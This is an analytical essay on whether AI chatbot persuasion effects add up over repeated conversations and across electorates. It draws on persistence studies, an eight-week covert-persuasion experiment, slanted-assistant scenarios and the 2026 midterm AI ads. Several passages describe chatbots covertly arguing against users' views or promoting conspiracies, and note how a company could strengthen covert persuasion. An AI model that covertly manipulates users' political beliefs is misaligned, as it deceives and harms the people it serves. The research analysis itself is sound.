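David Funder and Daniel Ozer extended the argument to psychology in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019). They describe a correlation of 0.05 as very small for explaining single events but "potentially consequential in the not-very-long run". In an experiment with two equal-sized groups, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of about 0.1 SDs, or 3 scale points if the SD is 30. Critics of AI persuasion research often call effects of this size "small".

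In baseball, a hit in April still counts in September, and getting one hit doesn't make the next one harder to get. Persuasion may not work this way. For shifts in opinion to add up like hits, a person has to have several conversations about the same topic, all pushing in the same direction. Some of each conversation's effect has to last until the next one, and the fifth has to work about as well as the first, even if the person has already heard most of the arguments. Friends, news reports and rival campaigns also must not push the person back in the meantime.

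Psychologists disagree about how much a researcher has to show before claiming that small effects add up. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow argued in 2022 that most psychological phenomena have many causes with small effects, and that small effects can have substantial consequences at scale and over time. Primbs and colleagues replied that such a claim needs evidence, or at least an argument that someone could prove wrong. Otherwise, they warned, it would justify calling any small effect important. Anvari and colleagues likewise asked researchers to explain why an effect would grow and consider what might counteract it.

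For persuasion, the critics have the better case, because evidence about repeated exposure to political messages points in both directions. Facebook users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment saw about 140 political advertisements in six weeks. At one scale point each, adding them up would again exceed the whole scale, yet removing them made no detectable difference. (Most of them came from the user's own side, however.)

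Longer exposure can have a lasting effect on attitudes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), which reviews the evidence on media effects, cites a study by Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof of a newspaper boycott. People in Merseyside stopped buying *The Sun*, a tabloid hostile to the European Union, after its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster. Over the following decades, attitudes toward the EU became more favourable there than they would otherwise have been. Thirty years of a daily newspaper is far more exposure than any chatbot experiment has provided, and the study can't show how much each issue contributed. But it gives reason not to assume that repeated influence always comes to nothing.

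### A model of adding and fading

A simple model shows how much depends on fading. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by e scale points, and that a share r of whatever effect she has accumulated survives until the next one. After the first conversation the total is e. By the second it has shrunk to r × e, and the new conversation adds another e. After n conversations,

total = e + re + r²e + … + rⁿ⁻¹e = e × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

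If r is below 1, the total approaches a limit of e ÷ (1 − r). With e = 4 and r = 0.5, it goes from 4 to 6, 7 and 7.5, and never passes 8. At that point each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one. The table gives the total in scale points for other values of r, with e = 4 throughout:

| Share that survives until the next conversation | After 2 conversations | After 4 | After 12 | Limit |
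|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 10.9 | 15.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 28.7 | 40 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 48 | None |

These are levels immediately after a conversation. In the example with a limit of 8, the effect falls back to 4 before the next conversation, so researchers will measure half as large an effect if they survey people just before a conversation instead of just after it.

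The value of r also depends on how often people talk. If an effect halves every month, r is 0.5 for monthly conversations but about 0.85 for weekly ones, which raises the limit from 8 points to 27. For daily conversations the limit would be almost 180 points, which is impossible. The model is therefore at best a rough guide for widely spaced conversations and fails for frequent ones.

The model also applies only if every conversation pushes the same way. If a person talks alternately to a chatbot for a policy and an equally persuasive one against it, part of each conversation's effect cancels what remains of the previous one's. The shift in either direction then settles at e ÷ (1 + r), or 2.7 points in the example, which is less than the effect of a single conversation.

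Later conversations may also persuade less than earlier ones. Suppose the chatbot is running out of new arguments, so each conversation has half the effect of the one before, and half the accumulated effect still fades between conversations. The total is 4 points after the first conversation, 4 after the second, 3 after the third and 2 after the fourth, so the later conversations never raise it above the level reached after the first.

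Experiments are needed to determine whether a second conversation persuades less or more than the first. It may persuade less because chatbots persuade largely by supplying information, and a person can learn a given fact only once. In their 2026 project with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in the average AI conversation, so a second conversation on the same policy would probably repeat many of them. But people forget facts, and they may find a claim more believable when they hear it again. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* refers to many studies that found that repetition powerfully affects how audiences perceive a message.

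### How much of an effect lasts

Researchers measure persistence, the share of the immediate effect that remains later, by asking the same people again and comparing them with the control group. The main results are:

| Conversation | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on ten UK policy stances, 2025 | One month | Not listed here | Not listed here | 36% |
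| GPT-4o on a wider range of UK stances, 2025 | One month | Not listed here | Not listed here | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on immigration, five-point scale | Five weeks | 0.36 of a step | 0.21 of a step | 58% |
| The same, share who support the policy | Five weeks | About 13 percentage points | About 5 percentage points | About 38% |
| Leading AI models on ten UK stances, 2026 | Five to ten months | 12.9 scale points | 1.9 scale points | 14% |
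| Human persuaders on the same stances, 2026 | Five to ten months | 7.3 scale points | 0.4 scale points | 5% |

The two rows for Claude come from the same experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025, so the difference between 58% and 38% is due only to the unit. The values of e and r used in the model must therefore come from the same measure. The three-minute video in that experiment kept 57% of its effect on the five-point scale, almost the same share as the chatbot, so there is no sign that people forget a chatbot's arguments unusually quickly.

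Lin and colleagues also followed up with participants in their election study, and according to Scientific American, many still felt persuaded a month later. This suggests that the effect did not vanish at once, but it doesn't supply a value for r, because people can feel persuaded without differing from a control group.

Persistence can be much higher or lower than these figures. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a conversation reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction was undiminished two months later. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, however, almost all the effects on feelings about the opposing party had disappeared after four weeks or more.

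Kim and colleagues expect that lasting reductions in polarization may require repeated or sustained conversations. In the model, whether repetition helps depends on the time between conversations. If none of the effect lasts a month, r is zero for monthly conversations, and they don't build on one another. Weekly conversations still could if some of the effect lasts a week.

Effects on certainty may last for a few weeks too. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which chatbots tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. If this holds for longer contact, a chatbot that keeps agreeing with someone may harden their views less than feared. The experiments can't establish that, because repeated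 agreement from a familiar chatbot may affect people differently than initial agreement from an unfamiliar one.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 project by Hackenburg and colleagues. In September 2026 they invited all participants to answer the same questions again, and 2,782 people did so for the three studies of political attitudes, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9), so it may have disappeared completely. The AI's lead fell from more than 5 points immediately after the conversations to 1.5 points at the follow-up.

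Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. The AI's long, rapid messages gave people little time to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend to be less stable. Instead, the AI kept an estimated 14% of its immediate effect, compared with 5% for the humans. That difference is uncertain, because the upper end of the interval for the humans' remaining effect, 1.9 points, is about a quarter of their immediate effect of 7.3 points.

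The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they did not formally record a plan for it before collecting the data. About two thirds of the original participants answered, and they may differ from those who didn't. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, which makes the comparison between the two groups more trustworthy. Because the remaining effect is small, a difference of a point or so in either direction would greatly change the estimated persistence.

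### Why the long follow-up doesn't imply a shift of 74 points

It is tempting to put the ten-month result into the model. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, then

r = (1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.826

so about 83% of the effect would survive each month. With monthly conversations, the limit would be

12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.826) ≈ 74 scale points

A person who started at 40 would end up at 114 on a scale that stops at 100. The forecast also varies widely with the follow-up estimate. Replacing 1.9 with the ends of its confidence interval, 0.4 and 3.3, gives limits of about 44 and 101 points.

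Assuming that the effect fades at a steady rate is part of the problem. That assumption implies that 83% of the effect should remain after one month, but the 2025 British experiments found 36–42%. Extrapolating from the one-month result doesn't work either, because if only 39% survived each month, about a thousandth of a point would remain after ten months instead of 1.9 points. The two projects used different models and mostly different policies, so their persistence may really differ. But the more likely explanation is that the effect fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards, as memories often do.

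The forecast is still implausible with a more realistic decay curve. Suppose 39% of the effect remains after a month and about a tenth of the remainder disappears in each later month, which leaves roughly the observed share after ten months. Monthly conversations of 12.9 points each would then add up to a limit of about 62 points. Although most of each effect fades, what remains from many earlier conversations still adds up to a very large total if each remainder counts in full.

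The 74-point limit rests on the weak assumption that every later conversation would move people as far as the first. One reason to doubt this is that people have less room to move as they near the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 40 has 60 points of room, so the first conversation closes 12.9 ÷ 60, or 21.5%, of the distance to complete agreement. If every later conversation closes 21.5% of the remaining distance, and the effect shrinks steadily between conversations at the ten-month rate, the limit on the total shift falls to about 37 points, and the person would settle near 77.

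That figure at least fits on the scale, but it isn't a reliable forecast because it still assumes that a person finds the same share of the arguments convincing each time, that she comes back every month to discuss the same policy, and that nobody responds to the campaign. The persistence figures already include some of the effect of opposing arguments, since participants could hear them in daily life between the two surveys. But no one in their country was running a monthly persuasion campaign on that policy. If someone had been, opponents would have had a reason to start one too.

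Combining a single-conversation effect from one paper with a persistence rate from another can therefore give very different totals. For e = 12.9 and monthly conversations, the one-month persistence of 39% gives a limit of 21 points if that rate continues, while the ten-month follow-up gives 74 points. Only an experiment in which people talk with a chatbot repeatedly can show which total is closer.

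### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, did this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. They built their own chatbot and randomly assigned participants to one of three groups:

| Group | What participants used for eight weeks | What came afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | A chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally | No persuasive conversation |
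| Control | An unmodified chatbot | No persuasive conversation |
| Open persuasion | An unmodified chatbot | One openly persuasive conversation |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SDs, and a single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SDs. If ratings have an SD of 30, these shifts are about 1 and 11 scale points. On a question with two possible answers, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

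The open conversation makes the small covert effect much more informative. When a chatbot argued openly with people from the same sample, their answers to the same questions changed a lot. Without this comparison, the small covert effect could have meant that participants had firm opinions about the policy, or that the questions were too crude to detect a change. The open effect is also close to what the survey experiments found for policy opinions, so these participants were about as persuadable as usual.

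How large the effect could be matters more than whether 0.034 SDs differs from zero. Three groups of equal size would have had about 1,050 people each. If the analysis ignores first answers, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.085 SDs. Adjusting for first answers would reduce that to about 0.06 SDs if their correlation with last answers is 0.7. These margins are estimates from the sample size, not the study's own intervals, and dropouts over eight weeks would widen them. With either margin, the covert effect could be zero or as large as about 0.1 SDs. Even at 0.1 SDs, eight weeks of covert persuasion would have had less than a third of the effect of one open conversation.

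Timing could account for some of this gap. If participants answered the final questions right after the open conversation, its effect had no time to fade, while some covert exchanges were up to eight weeks old. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 SDs would drop to about 0.14 SDs, which is still four times the covert effect.

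It is less clear why covert persuasion achieved so little. The economic policy may rarely have come up, because the chatbot waited for a natural opening and most people use chatbots for work, homework and recipes. Suppose only one participant in ten raised the topic, and each of them had a single exchange about it, just before the final survey, that was as persuasive as the open conversation. The average effect over the whole group would be 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 SDs, almost exactly the published figure. In that case, the result would mainly reflect how few participants encountered the persuasion, and we could learn little from it about how repeated exchanges affect someone who has them.

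The topic may also have come up often, but with weak covert arguments. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't deliver dozens of claims in a row, but it might slip one unfavourable fact into an answer about something else. If everyone had one such exchange a week and effects faded to 40% of their initial size in a month, eight exchanges would add up to about 4.3 times the effect of one in the simple model. Each would then need an effect of only 0.008 SDs to produce the observed total, or about a quarter of a scale point with an SD of 30. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved people by about 0.3 points more for each additional checkable claim. A covert chatbot that added roughly one claim a week could therefore have had the observed effect even if the small shifts accumulated as the model predicts.

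Individual exchanges may also have worked without building on one another. People may have heard the same point several times, or unpersuasive answers they found elsewhere may have cancelled it out. If only the latest exchange mattered, and it took place a month before the survey, 0.034 SDs would be what remained of an immediate effect of about 0.085 SDs. That would be about a quarter of the open conversation's effect, a respectable result for a brief exchange.

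These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a company used its chatbot to persuade users more aggressively. If the problem was too little exposure, the company could increase the effect by having the chatbot bring up the policy more often. If the arguments were weak, the company could strengthen them. Either change would make users more likely to notice, and some might stop using the chatbot. If repetition itself doesn't work, more exchanges wouldn't help the company.

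To test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, researchers would have to randomize how often the chatbot brings up an economic policy. Simply comparing participants who raised the policy once with those who raised it ten times wouldn't work, because people who ask about it often probably care more about it and may be harder to persuade. Asking for opinions every week would also show whether the effect grows, levels off or comes and goes, though frequent questions about one policy might make participants suspicious.

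Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. For covert arguments about a single policy, this conclusion is reasonable and rests on the best evidence available. That evidence also counts against a simple version of the accumulation argument, in which many tiny nudges must eventually outweigh one strong push, because the nudges didn't come close to doing so over eight weeks.

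### What happens when people keep talking openly

The experiment doesn't test repeated open conversations. Each person in the third group had only one, and it moved them ten times as far as the covert chatbot did. A voter who enjoys arguing with a chatbot about taxes every week would hear many arguments and might not mind that it takes a side. It is unknown whether her tenth conversation would still have an effect.

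We also can't learn much from it about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A companion talks with the same person about many subjects and may earn more trust than an ordinary assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the people in their 2026 experiments were strangers to whoever tried to persuade them, and that relationships can make text messages unusually effective. They were thinking of friends and of doctors who write to their patients, but if some users feel similarly close to a companion, the single-conversation results could underestimate how much it persuades them. But a companion that keeps returning to politics might strain the relationship.

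Eight weeks is also short compared with the years for which people may use a chatbot. An effect of 0.034 SDs might be the start of a slow rise, or it might already have levelled off. If the weekly model above were right, the effect would have reached about four fifths of its limit by the eighth week, and further months of conversations at the same pace would raise it only to about 0.042 SDs. A slow rise like the one the newspaper boycott suggests would require effects that last much longer than a few months, or a chatbot that influences people on many related questions at once.

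*Talk2AI* (2026) describes more than 30,000 messages from 770 Italian adults who talked with persuasive AI in four waves, with a measure of persuasion after every session. Such data can show whether people change their views as much in the fourth session as in the first, and whether some people remain responsive for longer than others. But on their own, the data can't separate the effect of the fourth conversation from lasting effects of the first three.

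Many participants in the 2026 British project also had several conversations, but each one within a study concerned a different policy. These conversations show whether people stay persuadable after talking with a chatbot about something else, but not whether arguments about the same policy add up. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research and distinguish between conversations that sustain an effect and those that compound it.

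A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two. Researchers would assign people to four monthly conversations about one policy, only the last of the four, only the first, or none, and survey everyone on the same day, just after the last conversation. With e = 4 and r = 0.5, the model predicts 7.5 points for people who had all four conversations, 4 for those who had only the last, and 0.5 for those who had only the first. If the first two groups both ended at 4, repetition would maintain the shift in opinion without increasing it.

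## From individual conversations to elections and public opinion

Whether tiny effects on individuals add up to a large effect on a country depends on what one counts. A popular chatbot can hold millions of conversations, so people who worry about AI persuasion often conclude that the total effect is large even if a conversation rarely changes a vote. Lin and colleagues relied on a version of this argument in their reply to the referees.

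### Numbers of people and shares of the vote

Suppose that a campaign runs a chatbot in a district where 100,000 people will vote. Of these, 2% talk with the chatbot, and 1 in 25 of those who do switches to the campaign's candidate. That makes 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 80 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin between them changes by 160 votes, or 0.16 percentage points. (A person who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the margin by only one vote.)

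If the campaign does the same in a country with 100 million voters, it changes 80,000 votes. That sounds far more impressive, but the number of votes a candidate needs has also grown a thousandfold, and the margin still changes by 0.16 percentage points. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula:

change in vote share = share of voters reached × net share of them who switch

To have a larger effect on the result, a chatbot has to reach a larger part of the electorate or persuade more of the people it reaches. Suppose that 40% of voters use an AI assistant that favours one candidate, and that it moves 1% of its users to that candidate. Each user is only a quarter as likely to switch as someone who talks with the campaign's chatbot, but the effect on the margin is five times as large:

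| Hypothetical example, 100,000 voters | Campaign chatbot | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who use it | 2% | 40% |
| Share of users who switch | 4% | 1% |
| Votes that switch | 80 | 400 |
| Change in vote share | 0.08 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| Change in margin | 0.16 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

The assumption that 1 in 25 people switches is within the range of Lin and colleagues' results. Their chatbots raised stated support for a candidate by about 1 to 2 percentage points in the US and by 5 to 7 in Canada. But Vargiu and Nai note that only about a third of the effect in that study remained after a month. If the campaign's conversations happened a month before the election and their effect faded as much, the 80 votes would shrink to about 27.

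Some outcomes depend on the total number of people persuaded. If an assistant talks 0.4% of 100 million people out of a vaccination, 400,000 people go without it, and each of them runs a higher risk of illness whatever the other 99.6% do. Donations add up in the same way. In these cases, a tiny effect on millions of people is a large effect. An election is different because votes for the losing candidate don't change the result.

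### Close elections

A small shift changes the outcome of an election only if the margin would otherwise have been even smaller. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had switched to Al Gore, Gore would have won. A chatbot as effective as the one the campaign used in the example would have moved about 4,800 voters.

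Few elections are that close. In the 2026 Democratic primary in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed beat Haley Stevens by roughly 1 percentage point, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the polls got it so wrong in two major Democratic primaries*. The campaign chatbot's effect of 0.16 points would have been far too small to reverse this result, and even the slanted assistant's 0.8 points would have fallen just short.

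Nobody knows in advance which races will be this close, so it helps to think in terms of probability. Suppose that the margin in a competitive race is equally likely to fall anywhere between a 10-point defeat and a 10-point victory. A candidate who gains 0.16 points on the margin turns a defeat into a victory only if she would otherwise have lost by less than that:

chance of changing the winner = change in margin ÷ 20

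This gives 0.8% for the campaign chatbot and 4% for the slanted assistant. If a party gained the same advantage in 40 such races, it could expect about 0.3 extra seats from the chatbot and 1.6 from the assistant. An extra seat or two can decide who controls a legislature, but only when the parties are also almost tied in seats.

Vargiu and Nai write that the modest shifts produced by political advertising "can matter a great deal in close races". The same is true of anything else that changes a few votes, such as the weather on election day. The possibility of a close race is a reason to take small effects seriously, but it doesn't make AI more important than other influences of the same size.

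### Rival campaigns and shared assistants

If the opposing campaign runs an equally good chatbot and also talks with 2% of voters, it wins back 80 votes. The two chatbots then change 160 people's votes without changing the margin. In practice the effects would cancel only partly, because one campaign may have more money, a better list of voters or a more persuasive model. If one side reached 3% of voters and the other 2%, the first side would gain a net 40 votes.

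In a contest like this, the gap between the two sides matters more than either side's effect compared with a neutral chat. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that access to the most powerful AI could become decisive, so that a campaign might defeat rivals who have stronger arguments or more talented advocates. In their 2026 project, 48% of people who had initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, 16.5 percentage points more than after talking with human persuaders.

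In a hypothetical ballot measure, each side talks with 1,000 of its opponents, one side using AI and the other using people. If the voters' new opinions lasted until the vote, the side with AI would win over about 165 more voters than its rival, changing the margin by 330 votes. Some people would have changed their answers after any conversation, but that affects both sides about equally. If the rival bought access to a similar model, most of this advantage would disappear.

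An assistant that many people already use is harder to counter. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these chatbots consistently favored a party, the other party could not respond within the conversation. It could still reach the same people through the news and its own advertising, and users who noticed the slant could switch products.

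Competition between assistants would help only if they leaned in different directions, and companies that train on similar data could end up with similar biases. Vargiu and Nai report that in Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates than for left-leaning ones, across countries and across models from different companies. This suggests that switching assistants may not always remove a bias, although a difference in accuracy is not itself an effect on votes.

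The assumption that a slanted assistant moves 1% of its users resembles the covert effect in the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. But their chatbot argued against whatever view each person held. In a population with equal numbers of supporters and opponents, such a chatbot would push the two groups toward each other and hardly change total support. A chatbot that agreed with everyone might push them apart, also with little effect on total support. To shift an election, a chatbot has to push most of its users in the same direction.

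### What the conversation replaces

The figure of 80 votes also assumes that the campaign would otherwise have left these voters alone. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Tappin, who worked on both British projects, compares this to medicine, where a drug can do better than a placebo and still be worse than the existing treatment.

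Suppose a chatbot wins over 80 of 2,000 voters. If volunteers phoning the same voters would have won over 50, using the chatbot instead adds only 30 votes. If the volunteers would have won over 90, the campaign loses 10 votes by replacing them, even though the chatbot persuades people.

Tappin notes that a chatbot also adds less when it replaces written messages or video advertisements, which may reach far more people. But if chatbots are cheap enough that a campaign adds them to everything it already does, or uses them to contact voters it would never have reached, the right comparison is with no message.

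*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and political information, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour, and that most people will continue to follow little political news. If so, much of what people hear from chatbots will replace similar messages from elsewhere. The prediction could be wrong, since people's habits may change as they use AI more.

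Without a slanted assistant, its users might have searched the web, watched a partisan news channel or ignored politics. If the channel is equally slanted in the same direction, replacing it with the assistant changes no votes. Tappin describes two experiments in which people used ChatGPT to explore US crime rates and vaccine safety. Their beliefs ended up more accurate than those of people who did no research, and about as accurate as those of people who searched the internet. The measured benefit of ChatGPT therefore depends on the comparison group.

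Tappin also distinguishes the size of an effect from the harm it does. A chatbot that wins votes with accurate information and reasonable arguments isn't obviously harmful. Persuasive chatbots often make inaccurate claims, but political advertisements also contain plenty of spin, so replacing advertisements with chatbots may not leave voters worse informed. This is a good argument about total harm, but it is less convincing as a defence of any particular chatbot that misleads people, because misleading advertisements don't make the chatbot's claims more acceptable.

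The choice of comparison can also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI techniques that lead people to make significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. Companies that break this rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Tappin found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. A court could compare the chatbot with no AI, a different version of the same chatbot, or the other sources a person might have used, and each comparison could lead to a different verdict.

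### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

If AI persuasion were already changing many votes, signs of it might appear in election results. Tadepalli looked for them in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, so Tadepalli expected effective AI persuasion to help them outperform the polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four percentage points in key races.

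The spending figures are broadly right. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the same total as Tadepalli, but attributes 90% of the advertisements to Republican-affiliated groups, which isn't necessarily 90% of the money. Deck also reports that spending was more than 3,000 times as high as in 2024. This implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, so part of the increase may reflect better tracking.

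The $187 million total is also small by the standards of American campaigns. It is less than 3% of spending on all advertisements, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

The true share may be higher, because some AI advertisements go unnoticed. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers find these advertisements by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for visual signs of AI, including deepfakes, which are videos that show people doing or saying things they never did. By early September they had found at least 164 advertisements, backed by just under $80 million, and they called this an undercount. The list probably leaves out advertisements whose use of AI nobody can detect, so the evidence is mainly about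 advertisements that people recognized as AI-made.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, gives the example of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, who was one of the most frequent subjects of deepfakes and won. The deepfakes therefore didn't cost him the election, but he might have won by more without them. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in advertising, so later ads may work better.

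Even a reliable estimate of these advertisements' effects would be weak evidence about chatbots. A viewer can't question an advertisement or ask for more evidence, and AI may only have made the pictures. Tappin's question applies here too. If Republican groups would otherwise have spent the money on ordinary advertisements, the effect of AI is only the difference between the effects of the two kinds.

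Conversations with campaign chatbots were too rare to visibly affect election results. If campaigns held 25,000 of them nationwide, roughly the number that Vector Political reported, and 1 in 25 people switched, that would be 1,000 switched votes. In an electorate of 100 million, the margin would change by 0.002 percentage points. One would therefore expect no visible effect even if the chatbots worked as well as they do in experiments.

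### What polling errors can hide

Morris (2026) confirms in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that the polls missed in the direction Tadepalli describes. Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 since 1998. They beat their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. The polls were off by almost 10 points in Georgia and by about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

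These errors are much larger than the effects in the two hypothetical examples. If AI had moved the margin 0.8 points toward Republicans everywhere, then without AI the polls would have missed by 4.3 points instead of 3.5. If the shift had been 0.16 points, they would have missed by about 3.7. Detecting either difference would require knowing the polls' error without AI more precisely than anyone does. An expert quoted in *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* considers it a good result when polls come within a point and a half of what they are meant to measure. El-Sayed led by double digits in surveys before winning the Michigan primary by about 1 point, so an influence large enough to decide that race could have been a tenth the size of the polling error.

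Comparing many races would help, but not enough to detect effects this small. If AI were used heavily in half of 100 races, and polling errors had an SD of 4 percentage points, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. That is twice the slanted assistant's effect and ten times the campaign chatbot's. Campaigns also don't choose at random where to use AI, so the two halves could differ for other reasons. A slanted assistant used nationwide would be even harder to detect this way, because there would be no unaffected races to compare.

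The gap between polls and results is also a poor measure of persuasion. If an advertisement changes a voter's mind in September and she tells a pollster in October, the polls already include the effect. Persuasion can create a gap only if it happens after the last polls, and many other things can create one too. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) quotes a political scientist who explained before the election that such a gap can come from late developments or from mistakes in the polls.

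Morris attributes most of the 2026 miss to mistakes about who would vote. In his own polls from September and October, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. Pollsters had reached the right people, but their methods for predicting turnout gave too much weight to past voting. If Morris is right, opinion changed little late in the campaign, and the miss provides hardly any evidence about persuasion. Morris (2025) reported in *Seven data-driven lessons from the 2025 elections* that Democrats had also done better than their polls in 2025, before most of the midterm campaigning.

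Other advertising makes the results still harder to interpret. In the two weeks to October 25, pro-Democratic advertisements accounted for 93% of spending in the Georgia Senate race, 84% in North Carolina and only 33% in Texas, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The polls underestimated Democrats by about the same amount in all three states, so late spending doesn't explain the errors in any simple way. But the many other messages could have hidden the effects of Republican AI advertisements.

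Tadepalli's evidence does give good reason to doubt that AI advertisements had very large effects on the midterms. If they had moved the margin 10 points toward Republicans, other factors would have had to move it 13.5 points toward Democrats to produce the observed miss, which is unlikely. But the evidence can't rule out a shift of a few tenths of a percentage point, or even a point or two.

### Foreign influence operations

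Tadepalli's other main evidence is the failure of the five covert foreign operations in OpenAI's first report. They scored low on the Breakout Scale, which runs from posts that stay within one online community to posts that provoke a political response. The scale doesn't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence about AI persuasion in general. Five operations are also a small sample, and OpenAI could report only those that used its own models and that it had detected. It would have missed any that went unnoticed, perhaps because their accounts seemed convincing. OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, before the models that outperformed expert human persuaders existed, though better arguments would not have helped much when hardly anyone was reading the posts.

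Tadepalli also describes a more recent case, in which the Midas Project, an organization that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts persuaded anyone. That may be right, but nobody measured the opinions of the people who saw them. The operators may also have used so many accounts to make the position look popular, which could influence politicians or journalists without changing the average voter's opinion.

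## What an average hides about individuals

An average effect is often enough to forecast an election, because the result depends only on how many votes change in total. To judge whether a chatbot harms some of its users, we also need to know how much its effect differs from person to person. All three of these groups have an average effect of 4 scale points:

| What happens in the group | Calculation | Average effect | SD of individual effects |
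|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves up 4 points | 1 × 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One in ten moves up 40 points, the rest don't move | 0.1 × 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Half move up 24 points, half move down 16 | 0.5 × 24 − 0.5 × 16 | 4 | 20 |

In the first group, everyone changes by the average amount. In the second, nine people in ten stay where they were and the tenth might go from 30 to 70, so no one changes by the average amount. In the third, the conversation backfires for half the participants, perhaps because the chatbot irritates them. Researchers call such differences between people effect variation.

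Summaries of the research can make the first pattern sound like the only one. Waldron (2026) writes in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 percentage points or more "in many cases". These cases are groups of voters in different experiments, and each group's figure is also an average.

At least one published average combined opposite effects. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In one of the four experiments, the chatbot had instructions to argue for the theory using only accurate information, and belief in the theory rose by 4.6 points on average. But in about 15% of these conversations, the chatbot didn't argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it.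 Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 8 in the others. The researchers could find this split because it was visible in the transcripts, but transcripts usually don't show which participants the chatbot persuaded.

### Why nobody can observe an individual effect

The effect of a conversation on one person is a difference between two ratings:

individual effect = her rating after the conversation − the rating she would have given at that moment without it

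An experiment can record a person's rating after a persuasive chat or after a neutral one, but not both under the same conditions. The control group supplies the average of the missing ratings, but not any particular participant's. Giving the same person a neutral chat first and a persuasive one later doesn't solve the problem, because by the second chat she has had more time to think and has already answered the questions.

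According to Huxiu, the *Science* feature on AI persuasion opens with a 45-year-old British woman who rated harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads or energy facilities at 0 out of 100 before a debate with Claude and 84.7 after it. Her first rating is an imperfect substitute for the one she would have given later without the debate. It is hard to believe she would have moved that far on her own, but a journalist choosing an opening scene from more than 2,000 participants will pick one of the most dramatic cases.

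Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Suppose that ratings have an SD of 30, that first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.7, and that nobody is persuaded. The changes in rating then have an SD of 30 × √(2 × 0.3), or about 23 points. If they are normally distributed, about 4% of people will rise by 40 points or more, and another 4% will fall by as much. In a control group of 1,000, about 40 people would therefore appear to have been persuaded. In the US election experiment, where ratings were much steadier, the same calculation gives an SD of about 11 points, and hardly anyone would rise by 40 points.

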